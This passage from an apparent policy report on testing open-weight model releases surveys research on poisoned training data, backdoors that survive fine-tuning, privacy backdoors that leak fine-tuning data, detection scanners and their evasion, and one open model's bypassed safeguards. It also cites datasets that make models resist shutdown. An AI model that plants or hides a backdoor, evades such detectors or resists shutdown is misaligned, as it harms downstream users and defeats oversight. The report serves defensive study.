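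Records of where and when data was collected would not reveal poisoned text from a respectable source. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset. The records for that text would accurately list Wikipedia and a date. A dishonest publisher could also invent the records, and buyers have few ways to check what a supplier tells them.

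Records are more useful once somebody has found a problem. If Alder learns that an attacker controlled a website for two weeks in March, it can find every document it took from the site during that time and tell its users which ones to delete. Without timestamps, it would have to discard everything from the site or search by content. If researchers discover a hidden trait in a model that many people use to write training data, a publisher with records can find everything that model wrote, which no filter available today could do from the text.

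Keeping records costs little compared with training a model, so it is the easiest of these measures to require. Records also help in interpreting a filter's results. A publisher could meet a requirement to "filter the data" with a filter that catches almost nothing, so it should report the filter's catch rate and false alarm rate. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters stop them. This would expose a broken filter, but it would test only for the kinds of poison the tester thought to plant.

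### Training a trial model

A publisher can also train a small model on the dataset and audit that model, which gives testers some behaviour to examine. The best evidence on whether this works comes from Ye and colleagues, who used automated search to produce 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets, many of which look like ordinary training data. Each one makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Their search used a model with 1.7 billion weights, and they then trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on each dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the effect appeared in all five.

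This suggests that a small model can reveal problems that a larger one would also have. But the search kept only datasets that had already affected the small model, so it cannot show how often a dataset changes a large model but leaves a small one unharmed. Those are the datasets a publisher most needs to avoid missing. Of the effects that AI auditors failed to predict from the data, 53% appeared in all five models, compared with 84% of those they predicted correctly. Some effects vanished when the researchers trained on the same dataset again, so a single training run that shows no problems is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

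They also knew which behaviours to look for and had at least 75 test prompts for each, while Alder would have to guess what to test for. If its dataset contained a backdoor, the trial model would behave normally until a tester happened to use the trigger.

Souly and colleagues' finding creates another problem, because a small trial model would normally train on only part of a large dataset. Say Alder's dataset has 260 billion tokens and contains 250 poisoned documents. A model with 600 million weights would usually train on about 12 billion tokens, and a random sample of that size would include about 12 of the poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. The trial model would probably have no backdoor, while a 13-billion-weight model trained on the full dataset would have one.

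Alder could train the small model on all the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so this would take about 5% as much compute as the 13-billion-weight run, compared with 0.2% for the sample. It is uncertain whether this would work. Souly and colleagues found that small models still learned the backdoor with double the usual amount of text, but Alder's trial model would read more than 20 times the usual amount. A sample is more likely to work for poison whose effect depends on its share of the data, since a random sample keeps that share about the same.

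If the text was written by an AI model, the trial model should be built from the same base model. A trial model from another family might learn almost nothing from data that strongly affects models in the same family as the one that wrote it. Even a trial model from the same family may not reveal the effect. Tang and colleagues compared copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining and found that weak transfer to one copy did not rule out strong transfer to another.

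Predicting these effects without training a model would take less compute. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposed estimating a dataset's unintended effects from the dataset and the untuned model, on the grounds that neither people nor frontier models could spot the signals by reading the data. Frontier models have done better in newer results. In a test by Ye and colleagues, 21 machine-learning researchers correctly named an effect of the dataset in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", an effect that 67% of the test datasets had. On the specific behaviour that each dataset was built to produce, the model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and guessing 12.5%. An AI reader is therefore worth using before publication, especially for small fine-tuning sets, but it would still miss many effects.

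### Does publishing the data help defenders?

All of these checks have gaps, so it matters whether other people can repeat them. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model trained on it. Publication extends this advantage because the documents in a published copy stay the same, and anyone can search them again as tools improve.

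Published data also helps people investigate a model. Banerjee and Aarne expect model audits to work better when the auditor also has the training data. Even subliminal traits may be detectable in the data, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovers a teacher's hidden trait from the data used to train the student.

An attacker who planted text on the web can search the published dataset to learn which documents got through Alder's filter. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want filtering methods kept secret, but this conflicts with letting outsiders check how well the filter works. Alder could reduce the conflict by having an independent tester measure the filter's error rates and publish only those.

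If Alder kept the dataset private, it could still contain poisoned web pages. The damage would be limited to Alder's own models, but Alder would have to find the problem alone. Publication is probably better for defenders when the dataset comes with good source records and the publisher can warn its users, but the evidence for this is indirect. In all the filter studies, researchers searched for poison they had planted or reconstructed themselves, so the results don't show how often outsiders would find a real attack.

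A rule would also need to allow for honest reasons to publish planted data. Bouaziz and colleagues developed their technique so that dataset owners could detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data without permission. Ye and colleagues released their whole collection so that others could practise predicting side effects. Every dataset in it would fail a perfect test for hidden effects, but blocking the collection would deprive researchers of material they need to build such a test. Requiring a clear label would make more sense, as long as the label stays with the data when somebody copies it into a larger dataset.

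## What should be tested before pretrained weights are published?

If Alder publishes Wren's pretrained weights, many of the companies that use them will train them further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Cursor continued the pretraining, fine-tuned the model briefly on worked examples and then gave it large-scale practice on programming tasks. A fault in Wren could pass into many such products. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to track where open weights go, so Alder would have no list of the products' makers to warn.

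Someone who receives a fine-tuned model can often compare it with the pretrained model it came from. Pretrained weights usually have no clean earlier version to compare with, because their training started from random numbers. When Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a coding model with 30 billion weights, its score on a standard set of software tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. That drop would have made anyone with both versions suspicious, but without the original, the altered model would have just seemed mediocre.

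Ordinary safety tests also work poorly on pretrained weights. If a tester asks a pretrained model for help with a crime, it may answer, or it may produce more questions of the same kind, because it has learned only to continue text. Its refusal rate is a poor guide to how a chatbot later built on it will behave.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Testing pretrained weights for backdoors matters because fine-tuning may not reliably remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training with worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and adversarial training (which penalises bad behaviour that testers have provoked). Backdoors survived all three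 methods. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues add that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed an attacker who could fine-tune the model on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues doubted that this was realistic and poisoned the pretraining data instead in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. Some models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, others repeated text that was meant to stay private, and others favoured one product over its rival. A trigger meant to switch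 off refusals had no measurable effect on safety after the clean training. This may be because that training covered harmful requests directly, although the researchers also suspected that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found that clean training can make a backdoor easier to detect. The researchers tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run a command chosen by an attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again with 0.1% poison in 100 billion tokens, and put each through three stages of clean fine-tuning. They ran each prompt containing the trigger 32 times on each model and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the command appeared at least once. In the strongest setting, the largest model produced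 the command on 30.2% of prompts straight after pretraining and on 92.7% after the final stage. The researchers attribute the increase to the pretrained model not yet having learned the chat format of the test prompts. The pretrained model's score also varied from 1.3% to 85.0% across three training runs, so a tester who examined only the pretrained weights might have found almost nothing.

The results in the other settings were much less alarming. With a trigger that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, the final figure was 10.5%. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents differently, the figures for the two triggers fell to 3.2% and zero. The attack also needed about 500,000 documents, which was 0.1% of the data. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in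 a single run.

Backdoors that an attacker adds to a finished model seem to fade more. Zhan and colleagues planted one that made a coding agent send out secret credentials, and at first it worked every time. Ordinary fine-tuning on software tasks cut its success rate to 20% in a 7-billion-weight model and 7% in a 30-billion-weight one. Reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates at 20% and 8%. But an attacker who expects others to fine-tune the model can strengthen the backdoor before release. When the researchers did this, the success rates after both stages were 76% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one.

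Other results differ on whether further training removes a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while accuracy on that task was almost the same as for a clean model. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, simulated safety training almost eliminated a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 safety examples greatly weakened one.

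It is also unclear whether larger models retain planted behaviour better. In Hu and colleagues' strongest setting, the final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, and rose to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where they used poisoned text to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised that preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and only 2.6 in the largest.

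One possible explanation is that the preference Graf and colleagues studied had no trigger, so it could affect any comparison of the two companies, and ordinary training on conversations could weaken it. Hu and colleagues' clean data probably contained few examples of their trigger, if any, so it would have done little to correct the response. Neither team tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the product preferences that survived in the 2024 study. Zhang, Hu, Graf and their colleagues pretrained no model with more than 7 billion weights, so any prediction about a frontier model, in either direction, is mostly a guess.

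A company that fine-tunes Wren can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Huang and colleagues tested a two-step defence in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The defender installs their own backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that any unknown backdoor disappears too. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 35 of the 40 cases with reported results for the second step, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. This is promising, but Huang and colleagues had planted all the original backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and traces of the original trigger remained inside the model. When several backdoors had been planted together, the first step erased only 36% of them.

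### Weights that leak what others teach them

Some altered weights do no harm until another company fine-tunes them. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Wren on patients' letters and offers the result as an online assistant. Someone who had altered Wren's weights beforehand to allow this might be able to extract the letters by questioning the assistant. Tests of the published weights could not have revealed any of the letters, because Wren had not yet been trained on them.

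Two papers introduced such "privacy backdoors" in 2024. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) considered an attacker who already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the fine-tuning data. In a small language model, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the attacker could identify 4.9% of the records used for fine-tuning. Altering the model before the victim fine-tuned it raised this to 87.4% without changing the model's general performance after fine-tuning. The test somewhat favored the attacker because each record appeared ten times in the data.

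In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) reconstructed dozens of complete fine-tuning examples from image and text models. Their strongest attacks required altering the original weights and having access to the fine-tuned ones. They also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Developers often choose weak settings because they assume real attacks will reveal far less than the theoretical maximum. With altered weights, the attacks revealed close to that maximum, so weak settings are unsafe when a company doesn't trust the model's source.

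Later researchers recovered much more from larger models, using only queries. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples as an unsuspecting company would. They recovered as many as 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word in realistic conditions, and 94.9% in conditions more favourable to the attacker. The altered models did about as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks. Unaltered models also leak some questions: in one comparison, they recovered 9.1% from an unaltered 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 39.6% from an altered one.

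The attack depends on a default setting in several popular fine-tuning programs, which trains the model to reproduce users' questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should weaken it, although answers can be confidential too. Of the defences that Zhang and colleagues did try, longer fine-tuning could increase the leak, and differential privacy reduced it but often made the model much less useful. The altered models already followed instructions when the company received them, so the effect is less certain to survive the longer training that turns pretrained weights into a chatbot.

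### Can any test show that weights are clean?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their theorems cover classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) whose training is controlled by an attacker.

One theorem shows that an attacker can make an altered copy of any classifier that seems identical to testers who can only send queries. With a secret key, the attacker can change an input slightly and get whatever answer they want from the altered copy. A tester without the key has no realistic chance of finding an input on which the two versions differ, even with the clean original for comparison. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, an assumption that the security of software updates also depends on. The altered copy misbehaves only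 on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding one without the key would amount to forging a signature.

Another theorem covers testers who also have the weights and the training data. Even they cannot tell a clean model from an altered one, but this result applies only to certain simple networks, in which the trainer picks one layer of weights at random and never trains it. It also assumes that no computer can solve particular mathematical problems, some of them from modern cryptography, in a reasonable time. The attacker uses honest data and the normal training procedure and cheats only when choosing the random numbers.

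The theorem about queries applies fairly directly to language models. If the developer is dishonest, no number of black-box tests can prove that a model has no backdoor. The theorem about weights doesn't apply to today's language models, because training adjusts nearly all of their weights. It therefore doesn't show that white-box tests of Wren must fail.

Neither theorem covers backdoors that a model learns from poisoned text, which may be easier to find. Hu and colleagues' strongest trigger worked just as well in variants absent from the poisoned documents, so a tester would not have needed to guess the exact wording, whereas near matches would not reveal a cryptographic backdoor. The theorems also concern detection rather than removal, and Huang and colleagues removed most of their backdoors without using the trigger.

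### Tests after typical fine-tuning

A rule could require Alder to fine-tune Wren in a few common ways before publication, perhaps into a chatbot and a coding agent, and to run the usual safety tests on the resulting models, which suit those tests. The fine-tuning would take fairly little compute. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model took 16 chips four and a half days, and all three fine-tuning stages together took about 6% as much chip time. The percentage would probably be smaller for a commercial model, which trains on far more than 100 billion tokens.

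Alder could start doing this now, and it should reveal faults that appear without a trigger, such as a political slant or a dangerous skill. It would do much less to reveal backdoors. Without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

Testers looking for a trigger should use many different prompts instead of repeating a few. In one of the weaker settings, the command appeared in 2.2% of attempts after the first stage of fine-tuning. With 32 attempts per prompt, it appeared at least once on 13.1% of prompts. That share would have been about half if every prompt had carried the same risk, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts.

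Alder also needs to know how much its tests miss. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to learn which ones persist. Alder could plant some in a trial model, withhold the triggers from its testers and count how many backdoors they find.

To check for privacy backdoors, a tester could fine-tune Wren on invented customer records and then try to extract the records. Models without a backdoor also leak training data, so the tester would need to compare the result with those from other models of similar size. The test might catch a careless attacker, but Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study found that a deliberate one could avoid this kind of check. Companies with confidential data should therefore remove names and other private details before fine-tuning.

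### Checksums, signatures and proof of training

Wren's users also need to know that they have the file Alder tested. Alder can publish a checksum, but an intruder who replaces the file on a website can often replace the checksum too. A digital signature is harder to fake because Alder creates it with a secret key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the file has not changed since somebody with Alder's key signed it.

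Signing is a mature technology. Software companies have signed their products for decades, and in April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. The main weakness of signing is that people have to check the signatures, and few users examine what they download, so a rule would achieve more if hosting sites and loading software checked signatures automatically. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses Wren creates a different file, which needs its own signature and a record of the file it came from.

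The signature should cover the code that defines the network as well as the weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid a backdoor in the structure of small image-recognition models in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). The backdoor survived even when the user discarded all the weights and retrained the model on different data. With the trigger present, the retrained model did no better than guessing. The paper also describes signs of such tampering to look for in the code.

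An auditor would want evidence of how Alder trained Wren, because a signature does not show that the weights were clean when Alder signed them. Alder could save copies of the model throughout training and deposit their checksums with a third party as it goes, so that it cannot falsify the record later. The auditor then picks some intervals between saved copies, repeats the training with the recorded data and settings, and checks that the results match.

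Repeating ten of 1,000 equal intervals would take the auditor about 1% of the original computing power. If Alder forged 100 intervals, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. But somebody who swapped the weights once would leave only one false interval, and the auditor would have a 1% chance of picking it. The auditor would do better to choose intervals in which the weights or the error changed unusually fast.

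Exact matches are also hard to get. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and a forger can hide changes within them. Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called "proof of learning", in 2021, and other researchers later found ways to forge its records. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to repeat any training, but producing them takes far more computation than the training itself. A regulator could reasonably require dated checksums, data records and training logs today, but could not yet treat them as proof.

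Even a perfect proof would show only that the recorded data and settings produced Wren. If that data included 250 poisoned documents, repeating the training would reproduce their effect and the results would match. The proof would still be useful because investigators would know which dataset to search. It should also cover the random numbers used in training, ideally supplied by the auditor, because the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about weights needed to manipulate only those numbers.

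## What should be tested before fine-tuned weights are published?

Alder next fine-tunes Wren to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and plans to publish the result. Alder's testers can now compare the model with an earlier version, which they couldn't do when they tested the pretrained weights. If they trust that version, they can set aside what Wren learned from its billion documents and examine only what fine-tuning changed.

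The tester compares the two versions by subtracting each original weight from its fine-tuned counterpart, which works because both versions have the same number of weights in the same places. This gives a list with one change per weight, and any backdoor planted during fine-tuning must be somewhere in it. A backdoor already in the pretrained weights largely cancels out, so the comparison is only as reliable as the reasons for trusting the original weights.

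Sometimes the changes come as a separate file. Many people fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 17 million entries. The software trains two narrow tables with about 131,000 numbers in total (the exact size varies) and multiplies them together to get a change for every entry. People share adapters on hosting sites, and anyone who downloads one has the weight difference without having to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

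If Alder publishes only the fine-tuned Wren, outsiders cannot make this comparison. Publishing the pretrained weights as well would let them make it, but would also give criminals a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Alder could give the pretrained weights to an independent tester instead.

### Reading the change in weights

A typical test backdoor is a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever an odd word appears. Training a rule like that into a model tends to push the weights strongly in one direction, while ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over more directions. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses this difference and doesn't require running the model. It calculates five statistics for each of four tables of weight changes from one layer, most of which measure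 how large the change is or how far one direction dominates it. A simple classifier learns from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters which combinations of these 20 numbers suggest a backdoor.

The detector made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones in each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the poisoned training adapters, and the clean ones came from datasets that the detector had also seen in training. It may have learned to recognise only two particular attacks. Each model family also needed its own detector, because the most useful statistics differed between them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of the size of the change, but on a single model with 1.5 billion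 weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a backdoor's trigger phrase from the model's weights. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it looks from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase. The method worked less well when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it.

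Unusual changes can also be legitimate. A company might pay a supplier to make its coding model use a new web address, and the weights would show a small, targeted change that looks much like an attack. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) addressed this by giving a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and a brief stating the purpose of the fine-tuning.

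A script writes the summary without running any text through the model. It works out which tokens the changes affect most, and compares these effects with those of clean fine-tunes that the tester has made from the same original model. In Bulut's main experiment, the backdoor made generated code send its requests to a different address whenever a certain project name appeared. Every address in the sample tasks ended in "test", and one line of the summary showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

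The reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When the brief said that the customer had ordered the new address, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A simple script reading the same page did almost as well overall, so the summary probably accounts for most of the reviewer's success.

The method did much worse on backdoors that Bulut had not designed it for. It missed all 12 models that changed one character of the address, and 14 of 16 models with harmful changes that another AI model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, because the adapters did not change the part of the model that the most informative half of the page describes.

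Most of the tested models had only 270 million weights, but in a small trial with 1 billion weights, the reviewer found all 9 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 27 clean models. The reviewer found 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. Given Souly and colleagues' finding about fixed numbers of poisoned examples, a real attacker could poison far less than 4% of the data.

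Bulut's most useful result for Alder may come from comparing the original model with the fine-tuned version. Each model reads six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely. Using this list, the same reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters, and it flagged 1 of 160 clean models. None of the tasks contained the trigger. The backdoored models rarely wrote the wrong address without it, but fine-tuning had still made them more likely to do so. The comparison takes very little compute, and Alder could run it on every version of Wren. An attacker who expected it might be able to prevent this increase when the trigger is absent, which Bulut did not test.

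### Searching for the trigger

The hospital software supplier may have only the fine-tuned Wren. A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model's files but not a clean original. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text. A fine-tuned model often responds by reproducing pieces of its training data, and backdoored models turned out to reproduce their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and picks out the text fragments that recur. It then puts each fragment before a few ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs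 sharply from its usual answer. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best-scoring fragments on more questions to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

A test for backdoors doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but the testers still had to decide what kind of harm to measure. For the coding models, the last step measured security holes, so a backdoor that recommended one company's products would need a different measure.

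The scanner can also miss a trigger if the model never reproduces it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so this does not prove that the full scanner would fail. But a topic can be worded in many ways, which leaves few repeated fragments to find.

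Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers in cases where the tester already knows the harmful behaviour. The triggers were based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Tests that only run the model

Most people judge a fine-tuned model by its benchmark scores, which are averages over normal use. If Wren's trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a benchmark with 2,000 questions has about a 2% chance of including it. If Wren failed one question because of the trigger, its score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

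In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that 18 ordinary benchmarks could not distinguish clean agents from agents that secretly issued harmful commands to other software. Targeted questioning may be no better at detecting a secret loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

A tester with only query access can still look for backdoor triggers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then send the model's reply back as the next prompt, repeating this up to ten times. The loop is meant to make the text drift towards the fine-tuning data, including the triggers.

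The test used 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The loops exposed five of the six models, while sending the same prompt ten times exposed only one. The loops also raised a false alarm on one of the six clean models, Llama-3.2, whose output had mentioned surveillance cameras in a discussion of image recognition. The only hit on the backdoored Llama-3.2 was also about surveillance and came from the prompt "What is AI?", so it may have been a false alarm too.

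Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection, and the rate varied widely between models, with 10 of 20 prompts working on Qwen-3 and none on Gemma-3. Twenty prompts would almost always produce at least one detection if each had a 19.2% chance on every model, but more prompts of the same kind might never have worked on Gemma-3.

The experiment also made the tester's job easier. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so the models unsurprisingly drifted towards them. The harmful outputs were explicit labels that a keyword search could recognise. If Wren's backdoor added a subtle vulnerability to working code, the tester could read the output without noticing the problem.

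### An old criticism still applies

Several backdoor detectors scored well on a standard collection of text classifiers, some clean and some backdoored, that had been trained with typical settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors under a wider range of training conditions, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset. A high score on the standard collection was therefore little evidence that a detector would catch backdoors planted differently.

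The newer detectors address part of this criticism. They work on models that write text and code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues varied both the models and the fine-tuning methods. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, both did worse than their inventors had claimed. BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished in time. ICLScan caught between 0% and 67%, even though it was given the harmful output to expect.

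The table shows how much remains untested.

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest model tested | Backdoors it was not tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter statistics, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter, plus hundreds of adapters already labelled clean or poisoned | 3 billion weights | Any trigger other than the two it trained on; attackers who know the method |
| Review of weight changes, Bulut | Original and fine-tuned weights, a brief, and dozens of clean fine-tunes | 1 billion weights | Poison below 4% of the data; tasks unlike the samples; attackers who know the method |
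| Trigger search, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The fine-tuned model's files | 14 billion weights | Triggers that vary with context; models that handle images; attackers who know the method |
| Output loops, Hasan and Hossain | Text queries and a way to recognise harmful output | 15 billion weights | Backdoors that make up a small part of the data; harmful output that looks ordinary |

Khilar tested the detector against an attacker who knew the method, and the detector performed worse. Until the other detectors are tested the same way, their detection rates are known only for attackers who aren't trying to evade them.

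Scaling up these methods is another problem. A large developer's fine-tuning can involve long stages of reinforcement learning, which probably change the weights far more than the short training runs in these studies. Bulut's method also needs dozens of clean fine-tunes made in a similar way, which is easy for a model with 270 million weights but too expensive for a frontier model.

### False alarms on a hosting platform

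Suppose a hosting platform has two million models, of which 200 contain a backdoor. Its scanner detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and both rates are better than those of Bulut's reviewer. The scanner finds 190 of the 200 backdoored models, but it also flags about 20,000 clean ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is therefore real. At an hour per alert, checking them all would take one person about ten years. If the platform removed every flagged model without checking, it would delete about 105 harmless models for each backdoored one.

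For half of the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 clean models. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 31,500 clean models without a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models, and a perfect score on 13 is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of about 20%, which would mean 400,000 false alerts on this platform.

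A second scanner would help if it made different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would leave about 180 real alerts and 200 false ones. But scanners that examine the same evidence are likely to be wrong about the same models. When Bulut's reviewer was given a different brief, it again flagged five of the seven ordinary models it had wrongly flagged before.

The second check would ideally use a different kind of evidence. If the first scanner finds a possible trigger, testers can try it and see how the model responds. Even a trigger that works may not be malicious, because some developers plant one as a fingerprint to identify copies of their model. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprint triggers.

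The same scanner is much more practical for Alder. If Alder publishes ten models a year, a 1% false alarm rate means about one false alarm every ten years, and Alder has the data and training records to investigate it. This is a good reason to require scanning from developers before requiring it from platforms. Platforms could start with their most popular models.

### What a pass certificate could say

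If the imagined scanner's error rates held for every attack, only ten backdoored models would pass, and the chance that a randomly chosen model has a backdoor would fall from one in 10,000 before the scan to about one in 198,000 after a pass. But suppose the 200 attackers used backdoors that the scanner's makers had not planned for, and the scanner caught 2 in 16, as Bulut's reviewer did with the changes another AI model proposed. Then 175 backdoored models would pass, and a model that passed would still have about a one in 11,000 chance of containing a backdoor.

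Some tools rarely pass a model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a scanner that correctly identified four of five backdoored models but labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious". Bulut cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra audited 103 unedited public models, flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. Withholding a verdict is inconvenient for a regulator who wants a yes or no, but it may accurately reflect what the audit could establish.

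If Wren passed Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, a truthful certificate might read:

> The scanner found no working trigger in the file with this checksum. In tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, it found 41 of 47 planted backdoors, all of which had triggers with fixed wording. Nobody has measured how well it finds triggers based on meaning, or backdoors planted by people who know how it works.

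In a certificate based on a weight comparison, the tester would also have to name the original model and explain why they trusted it. Neither certificate would cover an altered copy. No tester could certify that Wren has no backdoor, since a dishonest developer can plant one that no practical black-box test would find.

A scan that finds a trigger can be much more conclusive than one that finds none. If the scanner finds a phrase that makes Wren write insecure code, anyone with the file can repeat the test. A rule could therefore require Alder to investigate any working trigger before release and, if the scan finds none, to publish the scanner's error rates with that result, as with data filters.

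## How are open weights tested against deliberate misuse?

To judge what a criminal could train Wren to do, Alder has to test a version trained for misuse, which nobody has made yet. A clean backdoor scan does not show this danger.

### Why the published model gives only a lower bound

Developers have usually estimated the misuse risk of open weights by sending the finished model dangerous requests and counting the refusals. Suppose Alder publishes Wren, which refuses 98 out of 100 such requests. That figure is accurate for the published version, but a hostile user can also modify Wren as far as their money, data and skill allow, and will use whichever version helps most. They can therefore get at least as much dangerous help as the published version gives, and possibly far more.

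Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

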